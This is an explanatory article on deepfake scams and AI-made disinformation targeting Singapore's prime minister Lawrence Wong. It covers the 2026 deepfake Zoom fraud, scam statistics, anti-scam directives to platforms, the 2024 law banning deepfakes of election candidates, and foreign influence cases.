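# Lawrence Wong on deepfakes, online harms and election integrity

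## Lawrence Wong and the deepfake scams that impersonate him

Lawrence Wong (born 1972) is the fourth prime minister of Singapore. An economist and former civil servant, he entered Parliament in 2011 and became finance minister in 2021 and deputy prime minister in June 2022. He succeeded Lee Hsien Loong as prime minister on 15 May 2024 and remains finance minister. Since December 2024 he has also led the People's Action Party, which won the May 2025 general election.

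Since 2023, criminals have used deepfakes of Lawrence Wong's face and voice to take people's money. Deepfakes are realistic audio, video or images, made or altered with AI, that show a person saying or doing something they did not. The frauds are impersonation scams, in which the criminal poses as a trusted person or office to obtain money or personal data. Misinformation is a wider term for false content, whatever the motive, and disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. A fake Wong selling an investment is therefore disinformation, but Singapore treats it as fraud and has other laws for political falsehoods, including a 2024 law on fakes of election candidates.

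### What the fakes showed, and what Wong told people to do

In December 2023 a deepfake video showed Wong, then deputy prime minister, endorsing an investment scam. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024) records this deepfake video and another of Lee promoting cryptocurrency. Lee warned the public that month in a Facebook post, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore PM Lee issues warning after deepfake video*. He said scammers had also targeted Wong, and that they take real footage from official events and put new words into it.

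On 7 March 2025 Wong posted a warning that scammers were using deepfake images of him to promote money-making schemes and services for permanent-residence applications. The services are a plausible lure because governments do grant permanent residence. The Star's *Singapore PM warns of scammers using his deepfake images to promote products* reproduces the post, in which he wrote, "I have also seen them on my feed." CNA's *PM Wong warns of deepfakes of him promoting scam products, services* (2025) reports that the deepfakes also promoted cryptocurrency and that some of the videos used an AI clone of his voice. Wong told people, "Do not respond to these scams or share any of your personal information." He asked them to report the fakes through ScamShield, the state's anti-scam service, and urged victims to go to the police.

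His next warning followed a much larger fraud in May 2026. The Singapore University of Technology and Design's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026) summarises, in translation, a report from the Chinese-language Shin Min Daily News. According to the report, Wong cautioned people to verify unsolicited messages through official channels and stressed that officials would never ask for transfers or investments in this way, though the wording is the newspaper's. The advice had changed since 2025, when the scam was an advertisement and people could simply ignore it. An invitation that seems to come from the Secretary to the Cabinet is harder to ignore, so the recipient has to check it.

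### The Zoom meeting of May 2026

The police had already warned on 6 May about criminals posing as senior officials, and on 9 May they charged three people with SIM card offences linked to earlier cases. More cases followed. The scammers seemed to be targeting business people who had dealt with officials before, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), which describes one case in detail.

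The scam began when someone using the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, messaged the victim on WhatsApp and told him to attend a meeting with the prime minister. The scammers also emailed him from a Proton Mail account with the Secretary's name in the address, asking for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. The email included an official-looking letter of guarantee with Lawrence Wong's signature and a promise that the Singapore Government would repay the money within 15 business days. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement at the scammers' request.

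The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), published two days after the police's first release, describes footage they obtained of the meeting. The footage was entirely fabricated and appeared to show President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Wong, the minister Indranee Rajah and staff of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, along with Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates and people from the investment firm BlackRock. The hosts introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants, the fake officials gave a briefing on Hormuz, and a deepfake of Wong closed with remarks acknowledging the victim's attendance.

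Afterwards, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim and persuaded him to send at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million) to a corporate bank account in a series of transfers. The victim later became suspicious and, on 14 May, contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who had arranged none of it.

Apart from the video, the scam was an old kind of fraud that the police call business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as a supplier or a senior executive and gets someone to make a payment. The false sender, the forged letter and the urgency are all typical of it. A person who doubts an email will usually want to see or speak to the sender, and the scammers provided that confirmation with a video in which a president also appeared. This method was not new in 2026. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had already described a finance worker who paid out US$25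 million in February 2024 after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

The Zoom call was also cruder than it sounds. The police concluded that the clips were pre-recorded with false audio laid over them, and that all the speech came through a single account. The victim was therefore probably watching a recording more than taking part in a conversation, and the one line about his attendance must have helped a good deal to make it feel live. Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, points out that the scammers chose senior executives, who are used to deciding quickly when a matter touches the national interest, and exploited that habit. The non-disclosure agreement may have mattered as much as the video, because someone who has promised secrecy is slow to call anyone to check.

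Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, describes the case as part of a regional pattern in which criminals clone the faces and voices of national leaders. The official figures give only a little information about how common this is in Singapore.

### How large the problem is

Scams in Singapore fell in 2025 for the first time in eight years, from more than 50,000 cases to 37,308, and losses fell from S$1.1 billion to S$913.1 million, according to annual police statistics reported in The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). But cases involving impersonation of government officials rose from 1,504 in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, according to Asia News Network's *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers* (2026). The latest figures, in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), cover January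 to June 2026.

| Type of scam | Cases, first half 2025 | Cases, first half 2026 | Losses, first half 2025 | Losses, first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 19,644 | 16,821 | S$500.2m | S$410.6m |
| Impersonation of government officials | 1,772 | 1,363 | S$132.9m | S$90.8m |
| Business email compromise | 156 | 262 | S$19.5m | S$57.3m |

Impersonation of officials made up 8% of scam cases in the first half of 2026 and 22% of the losses. Victims of these scams lost an average of S$66,643, while the median loss across all scams was S$1,350.

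Very little official-impersonation fraud involves a fake prime minister. In 94.2% of cases, a caller claimed to be from a bank, another financial firm or a telephone company and passed the victim to a false official, who accused them of money laundering and told them to move their savings to a "safety account". In the other 5.8%, the callers posed as foreign as well as local officials. Those two shares add up to 100%, so either the Zoom case was lost in rounding or the police classified it differently. Four in ten victims were 65 or older, a different profile from that of the businessman on the Zoom call.

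The police classify scams by the story told and the channel used, so they don't count deepfake scams separately. A falling total therefore doesn't show that deepfake scams are falling. Losses from business email compromise, the category most similar to the Zoom fraud, nearly tripled. Fintech News Singapore noted two such cases, which targeted local companies for more than US$40 million combined, at about the time of the police advisory.

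### What the police can require of platforms

Wong's warnings are aimed at individual users, but his government has also put pressure on the companies that carry the fakes, through the Online Criminal Harms Act, which Parliament passed on 5 July 2023. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework in Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 for codes of practice* (2024), the authorities can direct an online service to keep criminal activity away from users in Singapore, limit users' exposure to a service that does not comply, and demand information. Josephine Teo, then Second Minister for Home Affairs, argued that the threshold for directions should be lower for scams than for other crimes because scams move so fast. Her argument appeared in *Can we create a safer online space?* (2023), published in the ruling party's magazine, Petir.

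The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Provisions in the Online Criminal Harms Act on Codes of Practice* (2024) describes further duties for services that the government has designated. A code of practice sets general obligations, and a company that ignores a notice to correct a breach commits an offence. The police can also issue a narrower implementation directive, which requires one company to put in place a specific system or measure.

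Meta, which owns Facebook, received the first such directive on 24 September 2025. Over the previous year, the police had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that used images of senior office holders, and they regarded Facebook as the top platform for this kind of scam. The directive required Meta to apply enhanced facial recognition in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). If Meta failed to comply, it could be fined up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told Parliament that the police would judge compliance from documents due by 31 October (*Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*, 2025).

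After the first directive, the police saw fewer Facebook scams impersonating the listed office holders, though the ministry gave no figure for the drop. Scammers then moved on to impersonating people who were not on the list. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) records that a second directive, on 27 January 2026, extended the measures to all other office holders and anyone the police judged at high risk of impersonation, with a deadline of 30 June for covering notable Facebook users generally. Four months after that deadline, the police were warning of a surge in Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated police officers offered to recover money lost to scams (AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026)). Facial recognition cannot match those officers to real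 faces if they are invented.

The evidence that the directives caused the fall in official-impersonation cases is weak. *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026) mentions the two together, but those scams usually happen through phone calls and WhatsApp, which a rule about Facebook advertisements does not cover.

In November 2025 the police also ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on iMessage and Google Messages from impersonating government agencies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). A broader code followed on 17 August 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) requires services to detect and remove material that impersonates a public figure with a verified account, warn users about unknown contacts, and show or hide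 an unknown sender's name and photo as the police specify. The last duty is relevant to the Zoom case, which began with the use of someone else's profile photo.

According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice* (2026), the code covers WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet. It does not cover Zoom or the email service that the scammers used. Companies had until 30 September 2026 to stop the spoofing of government accounts and have until 31 January 2027 to meet the other requirements. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026) requires companies to check advertisers' identities against government records and to review advertisements before they run. Parliament voted on 9 September 2026 to raise the maximum penalty for breaches to S$10 million.

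### Which checks last

"A vigilant population is ultimately the most important safeguard," Goh Pei Ming, Senior Minister of State for Home Affairs, told Parliament that day (Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). Police figures give this some support, since victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. In most cases, the scammer had not taken over an account, and the victim was the last person who could have stopped the payment. But vigilance can mean several habits, and some will become less useful over time.

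Looking for visual flaws is the worst of the recommended checks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore opened its 2024 advisory by calling deepfakes "indistinguishable even to the trained eye", then told readers to examine skin texture and eye movement, which won't help if deepfakes fit that description. In the Zoom footage, the police found speech out of step with lips, a distorted background and a partly hidden Zoom logo, but they found these flaws afterwards, when they knew the meeting was fake. The victim sat through the same meeting and paid. A visible flaw is good evidence of a fake, but better software will remove such flaws, and viewers who have learned to look for them may take a clean picture as proof that a video is real, when it is very weak evidence.

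Contacting the supposed sender by another route is much more reliable, because it does not depend on how good the fake is. It also exposed the Zoom fraud, but only after several million dollars had been paid. The recipient has to find the other route independently. In 391 cases in the first half of 2026, scammers wrote to people from the hijacked WhatsApp accounts of their contacts, so replies went to the scammers. For people who know each other, the agency suggests asking a question only they could answer. That is little use to people who get a message from a prime minister they don't know. It makes more sense for them to call his office or the ScamShield helpline on 1799.

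Another lasting safeguard is the rule that officials never ask for money transfers or bank log-in details over a call or by email. Anyone applying it would have stopped at the first email in the Zoom case, before any deepfake appeared. On 14 May 2026, the police list of things officials never do covered emails and phone calls, and two days later the police had to add video calls.

All this checking burdens the public. He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, said in the September debate that most people now know someone who won't answer unknown numbers or has given up internet banking for fear of scams (He (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). The government is trying to make real officials easier to recognise. All agencies now send text messages under the single name "gov.sg", and the police have recorded no scam messages from that sender. In August 2026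 they said they would pilot a common number prefix for official phone calls later in the year.

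## What the 2024 law on deepfakes of candidates forbids

Singapore's Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024, or ELIONA, bans realistic fakes of candidates during an election. A voter who hears a damaging recording of a candidate two days before polling has nobody to call to check it, and the candidate may not have time to answer it. Members of Parliament supported the law unanimously in October 2024. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, carried the Bill, so the official case for it is in her words and not Wong's.

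Government and opposition speakers both cited Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. He Ting Ru (2024), of the Workers' Party, said in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* that a fake recording appeared two days before polling, in which Michal Šimečka, a pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Šimečka and the journalist quickly denied that it was real, but Slovak media may not discuss election developments in the last days before a vote. Šimečka had been ahead in the polls and lost to Robert Fico. Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, said nobody could be certain whether the recording contributed to the result. He Ting Ru said political scientists had mostly concluded that it did not decide the result by itself. The case is therefore weak evidence that a deepfake can swing an election,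 but it shows how little time a candidate may have to answer one.

### The four conditions

Content breaks the law only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is online election advertising, meaning online material that one can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm the electoral prospects of a party or candidate.
2. Someone made or altered it digitally, whether with AI or with older methods such as Photoshop, dubbing and splicing.
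3. It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
4. It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

Under the law, election advertising can include an ordinary person's TikTok video. Only parties, candidates, their agents and people they authorise in writing may publish paid election advertisements, but citizens may post unpaid ones of their own, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*.

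Quite small alterations can make a depiction false. The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) gives some examples. In one, a candidate who opposed tax increases seems to support them. In two others, the candidate really did say every word. An editor has put a long pause between two sentences in the first of these. In the second, the candidate promised to build public housing "on this land" while standing on a vacant plot, but the video shows the speech being given at a temple.

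Realism is harder to define, and Teo conceded that the test was not an exact science. She said officials would look at whether the fake matches the candidate's features and mannerisms, whether the lighting and sound are consistent, and whether it uses real places, such as a familiar rally site. Only some people need to find the fake believable. Teo cited scam videos of the prime minister. Most MPs find it hard to believe that he would give investment advice on social media, she said, but they had all met residents who fell for such scams. The word "reasonably" narrows the test, since it should exclude beliefs that only the most credulous viewer would form.

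Sharing, reposting or boosting somebody else's fake counts as publishing it. A person has a defence if they can show that they did not know it was fake and had no reason to suspect it.

### How a candidate gets a fake removed

The ban runs from the Writ of Election, the order that starts an election, to the close of polling. Nobody is formally a candidate until nominations close, so before then the law covers people who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. A party that wants to surprise its opponents on Nomination Day can withhold a name, but that person then has no protection until nominations close.

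A candidate who finds a fake sends a request to the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, with a declaration that the content is false. Officials then test the content with detection software. Teo (2024) explained in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that one of their tools, AlchemiX, compares a suspect video with a recording of the speaker's real voice. Software may show that someone has altered a clip, but it cannot establish what a candidate said at a private dinner, so Teo put a lot of weight on the candidate's word. The Returning Officer can act without a declaration in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

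If the complaint is valid, the Returning Officer issues a corrective direction ordering a person, platform or internet provider to remove or block the content. Teo expected recipients to respond within hours. The penalties below are drawn from her account and the Bill as introduced.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Publishing a banned fake | S$1,000 fine, 12 months' jail, or both |
| Disobeying a corrective direction, for a social media company | S$1 million fine |
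| Disobeying a corrective direction, for anyone else | S$1,000 fine, 12 months' jail, or both |
| Knowingly making a false declaration, for a candidate | S$2,000 fine, a bar on standing for election, and possible loss of the seat |

He Ting Ru doubted that a S$1 million fine would worry companies as large as Meta. Teo answered that the figure matched other Singapore laws and that a fine would also damage a platform's reputation. In September 2026 Parliament voted for a maximum fine ten times as high for breaches of the anti-scam codes, which suggests that the government now thinks larger fines are needed to deter large platforms.

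Someone who thinks the Returning Officer has wrongly removed their content can send in evidence and, if that fails, apply to the courts for judicial review. The 2025 election period lasted 19 days, so a judgment could easily come after the vote.

### Hard cases

Labelling a deepfake as AI-generated does not exempt it from the ban, because, as Teo explained, viewers may miss the label and other people can remove it before sharing the video. Arizona, by contrast, allows deceptive deepfakes close to an election if the maker clearly discloses the use of AI, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*. Singapore's rule deals better with copies re-uploaded without the label. A label might still matter if it were so large that nobody could reasonably believe the video, because the video would then fail the law's realism test.

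The law also bans deepfakes that flatter a candidate. He Ting Ru mentioned videos from India's 2024 election in which AI made candidates appear to speak languages they do not speak. Candidates have little reason to report a fake that helps them, but Teo said rivals and members of the public could ask for a review. The Bill contains no general exception for a candidate's own campaign. Teo said an AI-generated video of a candidate reading a speech would break the law even if a person had written the speech. A party that cloned its candidate's voice to make a version of a real speech in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, would seem to commit the offence unless regulations exempt it.

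Memes and satire are legal when people would not take them for real. A picture of a minister dressed as Wonder Woman is clearly legal, but a deadpan parody with a perfect voice clone probably is not, even if its maker thought the joke was obvious.

A fake of a film star endorsing a candidate falls outside the law, which covers only depictions of candidates. Two MPs asked why. Teo replied by asking how influential a person would need to be, and who would decide. Those are real difficulties, but excluding non-candidates leaves a large gap. In April 2025 Marketing-Interactive (2025) reported on a fake video of Halimah Yacob, a former president who was not standing. Three months later Teo (2025), in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*, warned of manipulated videos from India in which Bollywood celebrities appeared to criticise government policies. ELIONA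 would not apply to such videos, so the authorities would have to use a more general law, such as the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), which covers false statements of fact.

A scam video of Wong posted by criminals during a campaign would be digital, false and, to some people, believable. But it probably would not be election advertising, because its makers would want money, not votes. This is an inference from the definition, not an official ruling, and Teo did say that officials would consider whether content could unduly influence voters. She also said that the authorities could act against deepfake scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act, which the police used to issue directives to Meta.

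### Objections in Parliament

He Ting Ru's party supported the Bill, but several of her objections concerned its exemptions, including the one for election news from authorised news agencies. She argued that reporters can describe a fake without reproducing it, and that readers who only skim headlines and pictures may think a reproduced fake is real. Teo replied that news outlets already show images from scams to warn people, and was puzzled that He Ting Ru wanted educational videos, which would probably have to show such content too. Slovakia's experience gives Teo's position some support, since the rule that kept the media there from discussing the election made the fake recording harder to counter. But the Bill does not require outlets to tell readers that the content is fake in order to qualify for the exemption, so an outlet that published a fake by mistake would apparently have the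 same protection as one that exposed it.

The other exemption is for private or domestic communication. He Ting Ru pointed out that disinformation often travels through private channels, and that the Slovak recording had spread widely on Telegram channels that supported Fico. Teo said the Returning Officer would consider how many people in Singapore could see the content, whether the group was open or closed, and how its members were related. The ban applies to a fake posted in a very large Telegram group that anyone can join, but not to one forwarded through hundreds of family chats, which could reach as many voters as a public post. Extending the ban to those chats would mean policing family messages, and He Ting Ru acknowledged the need to protect privacy.

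Yip Hon Weng and other MPs wanted an assurance that officials would treat all parties alike. Teo answered that the same period and tests apply to every candidate, that officials do not consider whom a fake helps, and that the government would tell the public about corrective directions. Those rules are even-handed, but the Elections Department, which handles complaints about fakes of Wong and of his opponents, is part of the Prime Minister's Office and so sits under Wong. That is not evidence of bias, but it makes it important that outsiders can check the decisions. Teo said the government would not reveal the full capabilities of its detection tools because wrongdoers could use the information to evade them. This is understandable, but it would make a disputed technical finding harder to challenge.

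Hany Soh raised the problem of the "liar's dividend", in which a dishonest politician exploits the existence of convincing fakes to dismiss a true recording as fake. Under ELIONA, he might also get the recording removed. Teo said this was why officials make their own technical assessment and why a candidate who makes a false declaration can lose the seat. That threat should deter a candidate who knows that other people witnessed the event. It is a weaker deterrent if the recording is the only evidence, and He Ting Ru noted that experts now disagree about whether some content is real. The penalty also applies only to requests made to the Returning Officer. A candidate who calls a true recording fake at a rally without filing a request does not risk it, although the recording then stays online.

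### The law's first election

ELIONA came into force in January 2025. Its ban first applied from the Writ on 15 April to the close of polling on 3 May. CNA found 73 election videos on TikTok that used AI between 15 and 19 April, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). That is about 15 a day, up from two a day over the previous month.

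Most of the videos were probably legal. Only 11 contained digitally generated or altered images of prospective candidates, and CNA described those as potential breaches. Wong appeared in seven of the 11. The most widely circulated had more than 70,000 plays and combined an AI-generated portrait of him with a synthetic voice-over in Thai. Its caption correctly announced that Parliament had been dissolved. If the voice was narrating rather than posing as Wong, it is hard to see what false words or actions the video attributed to him, or whose campaign it was meant to help. Another 16 videos put AI voices or avatars alongside genuine footage of candidates.

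Teo said in July 2025 that Singaporeans had not experienced a surge in malicious synthetic content, and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parody videos and light-hearted voice-overs. Neither her speech nor The Week's report mentions a corrective direction over a candidate deepfake. Since she had promised that the public would hear about such directions, her silence suggests that there were few or none, but only the Elections Department's notices could show this for certain. The foreign posts that the authorities blocked in April 2025 were a separate matter.

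Voters' accounts broadly agree with hers. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) reports a survey of 2,071 voters in the weeks after polling, in which 64.3% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the election. The paper suggests that there may have been little abuse, that ELIONA may have deterred it, or that voters may have seen fakes without recognising them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Just over half the respondents were confident that they could spot AI-manipulated content, but a Cyber Security Agency survey that Teo cited found that only one person in four could tell deepfakes from legitimate videos. The law did not stop people making AI videos about the election, since CNA's count rose sharply just as the ban began, but it may have discouraged deceptive ones.

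### Fakes published before the Writ

The ban did not cover the 64 videos that CNA counted in the month before the Writ, regardless of their content. He Ting Ru had warned that deception can start to sway opinion well before an election begins, and she and Yip suggested a longer ban. Teo replied that a ban could not start a set number of days before polling, because nobody knows the date until the Writ is issued.

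*Safeguarding Elections from the Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (Soon and Quek, 2024) reports that South Korea's 2024 rules banned AI-generated campaign videos for 90 days before an election, with exceptions for deepfakes that promote voting. Teo said such a law "can't quite apply in our context" because Singapore does not know its election date 90 days ahead, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods*.

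That reasoning rules out counting back from polling day but is compatible with duties that apply all year. In October 2024, Teo promised a new code of practice under POFMA, which she aimed to introduce in 2025. It would require large social media services to counter the abuse of manipulated content at all times, with measures such as labelling.

As of August 2026, the government does not appear to have issued the code on manipulated content. POFMA had three codes when Teo spoke, and the POFMA Office's *Regulations* page still listed three in May 2026, none on manipulated content. In March, Teo's ministry gave Parliament a list of safeguards against deepfakes without mentioning a new code (MDDI, 2026). On 5 August, the ministry told an MP that it was still following the development of watermarking and similar techniques and would assess whether to make them compulsory (MDDI, 2026). The codes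 that the police issued that month deal with scams and come under a different law.

A realistic fake of a politician published the day before a Writ therefore falls mainly under POFMA and other general laws. The authorities can order its removal under POFMA, but they usually require a correction and leave the falsehood online. Teo acknowledged that some people still believe a falsehood even after a correction.

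## Foreign influence and AI-made disinformation about Singapore

Much of the political content that has worried Singapore's government since early 2025 falls outside ELIONA, which covers only fakes of candidates during an election. In April 2025 the authorities blocked Facebook posts that were genuine but written by foreigners, which can make a post illegal during an election. Since late 2025, people who have not been publicly identified have posted hundreds of AI-made videos of invented news about Singapore, many of them about Wong. ELIONA does not cover an invented news video that doesn't show a candidate saying or doing something, even if everything in the video is false.

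### The Facebook posts of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, eight days before polling, the government announced that it had ordered Meta to hide several Facebook posts from users in Singapore. The media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, issued the order as Assistant Returning Officer under section 61N of the Parliamentary Elections Act, which provides for corrective directions. The Act makes it an offence for foreigners to publish online election advertising, even if it is true. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025) identifies three men whose posts Meta had to hide.

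Iskandar Abdul Samad, the national treasurer of the Malaysian Islamist party Parti Islam Se-Malaysia (PAS), expressed support for Faisal Manap, a Workers' Party candidate, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *MHA's Response to PAS's 15 Oct 2025 Statement* (2025). He praised Faisal for telling Parliament that religion and politics belong together in Islam, and hoped he would be "successful once again". Zulfikar bin Mohamad Shariff, an Australian who gave up his Singapore citizenship in 2020, accused several Malay-Muslim MPs of failing their community and wrote that it did not need another such MP. Singapore had detained him in 2016 for promoting the Islamic State group online. Mohamed Sukri Omar, who led PAS's youth wing in the state of Selangor, reposted Zulfikar's post.

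The government's case did not involve AI. The ministry objected that foreigners were using the posts to urge Singaporeans to vote along racial and religious lines. Legally, foreign authorship was enough. A Malaysian politician who backed Faisal for his views on housing would have broken the same rule, though the prime minister probably would not have called a press conference about it.

Wong called a press conference the next day. He said he was speaking as prime minister on "a matter of national interest", according to the transcript, *PM Lawrence Wong at the Press Conference on MHA Statement (Apr 2025)* (Wong, 2025). He asked the leaders of all parties to make their stand clear on foreign interference and two principles, that identity politics has no place in Singapore and that Singaporeans should never mix religion and politics. By identity politics he meant candidates appealing for votes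 on the basis of race or religion and championing one group over everything else. He argued that when one group does this, others organise and push back, and minorities end up with less room because the majority can push harder. Foreign powers can then exploit the division.

Wong also criticised a Singaporean activist who wanted Muslims to vote for candidates willing to advance his religious agenda. Malay Mail (2025) identifies him as Noor Deros, a religious teacher living in Malaysia. The ban on foreigners did not apply to Deros, so Wong asked voters to reject his message.

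This was awkward for Wong because he was also leading the People's Action Party in the election, and the posts attacked its Malay MPs and praised an opponent. Declaring support for his two principles did the party no harm, while the Workers' Party had to spend part of a nine-day campaign explaining a meeting with Deros. *GE2025* (2025), from the independent newsletter We, The Citizens, pointed out that the ruling party also meets religious groups, including conservative Christians, and saw nothing inherently wrong in either party doing so. Wong allowed for such meetings, which he distinguished from identity politics.

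### What the parties and PAS replied

Opposition parties agreed with Wong that foreigners should not interfere in Singapore's politics. Chee Soon Juan of the Singapore Democratic Party said he "completely agrees with the PAP" and told outsiders to stay out, as Mothership's *'Stay out'* (2025) reports. Tan Cheng Bock of the Progress Singapore Party doubted that Singaporeans were "so stupid" as to need advice from abroad. The leaders of the National Solidarity Party and Red Dot United also rejected foreign support. Wong welcomed the "clear consensus".

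The Workers' Party (2025) replied that it had no control over foreigners who endorsed its candidates and that it had promised Deros nothing. It also quoted Faisal telling Parliament that religion should stay apart from politics, almost the reverse of what Iskandar had praised him for. But part of the party's account of the meeting was misinformation, and it came from a real politician rather than a deepfake. The party's leader, Pritam Singh, had told voters that Deros gatecrashed the meeting. According to *MOS Goh Pei Ming's Comments* (Goh, 2025), Singh admitted in November 2025 that this was inaccurate, because Deros had an invitation and Faisal knew he was coming.

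Iskandar denied interfering. In The Vibes' *PAS leader denies attempt to interfere in Singapore's 2025 General Election* (2025), he said that he had written for Malaysian Muslims, had also featured a young candidate from the ruling party, and had never told anyone to vote by race or religion. He added that nobody had objected when he hoped for a Labour win in Britain. PAS first called the posts personal views and accepted Singapore's right to act. In October it defended them as "ordinary cross-border commentary" that was unlikely to sway anyone. The Ministry of Home Affairs asked why the men had posted at all if that was so. The ministry accepted that foreigners may comment on Singapore's politics, as foreign media regularly do, but said they may not try to influence voters for their own purposes. This distinction is problematic because much political commentary is also meant to influence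 voters.

Focus Malaysia's *Did the stern rebuke from Singapore amplify PAS's influence?* (2025) argued that Wong may have given PAS more influence by condemning it so publicly. Iskandar said his Facebook page was not particularly influential even in Malaysia. If he was right, more Singaporeans probably heard of his post from the government than from Facebook. Wong said Singaporeans had shared the foreigners' posts widely, which would be a good reason to respond in public, but he gave no figures.

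### Invented news on YouTube and TikTok

The broadcaster CNA analysed nearly 300 Chinese-language YouTube videos from more than 30 channels over three weeks in early 2026. Seven in ten attacked Wong, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. The videos had drawn millions of views since late 2025, though experts suspected that some came from bots. Titles called Wong the "shortest-serving PM", and one story claimed that his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to dismiss him, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026). Other videos claimed that big companies were fleeing Singapore and that a port in Hainan, in southern China, threatened its trade.

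The videos' makers remain unknown. They used computer-generated Mandarin voices and subtitles in traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in Singapore, and the same channels also attacked other world leaders. This suggests that the makers are outside Singapore, but they may not be a government, because the videos were cheap enough for almost anyone to make. Fawzi (2026), in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*, told Parliament that a 20-minute video reportedly costs one to two US dollars to make. At that price, 300 of them would cost at most US$600.

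ELIONA would not cover these videos because they appeared outside an election period. It probably would not cover most of them during a campaign either, because a narrator's claim that Wong is finished does not show him saying or doing anything. It probably would cover faked campaign-period footage of Wong announcing his resignation.

Fadli Fawzi, a Workers' Party MP, asked why the government had not used POFMA. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information answered in *MDDI's Response to PQ on POFMA Action On Allegedly AI-Generated YouTube Video* (2026) that Singaporeans would recognise the stories as made up, that news outlets had carried its statement, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos it knew of. YouTube told CNA that it had terminated the flagged channels for breaking its rules on spam and deception, according to Malay Mail (2026). The ministry admitted that similar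 videos had come back.

The removals are a sensible reason not to issue a correction, since a notice on a deleted video helps nobody. The claim that the stories were obviously false is a weaker reason, because the ministry offered no evidence of what viewers believed. RSIS (2026), a Singapore graduate school of international studies, warned that an official correction in English may never reach people who watch sensational videos in Mandarin. The Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao carried the ministry's statement, which partly avoided this problem, but people who get their news from YouTube may not read the newspaper.

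CNA then found more videos on TikTok. In July 2026, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported about 500 that made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than 3 million views in total. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reports over 550 videos from at least 30 accounts, posted between October 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 90% of the 550 were false or misleading, which is consistent with CNA's count. More than 98% used AI-made or altered material, usually an attractive woman presenting the news. One false story had Singapore's foreign minister begging China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore.

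The accounts reused scripts, voices and faces so that one maker could look like many people discussing the same thing. Experts at Nanyang Technological University told CNA that such campaigns may work even if viewers don't believe every claim, because repetition makes the claims familiar and people start to doubt what the government tells them. That is plausible, but CNA's counts do not measure it. The 550 videos drew three million views, about 5,500 each, from an unknown mix of Singaporeans, foreigners and perhaps bots.

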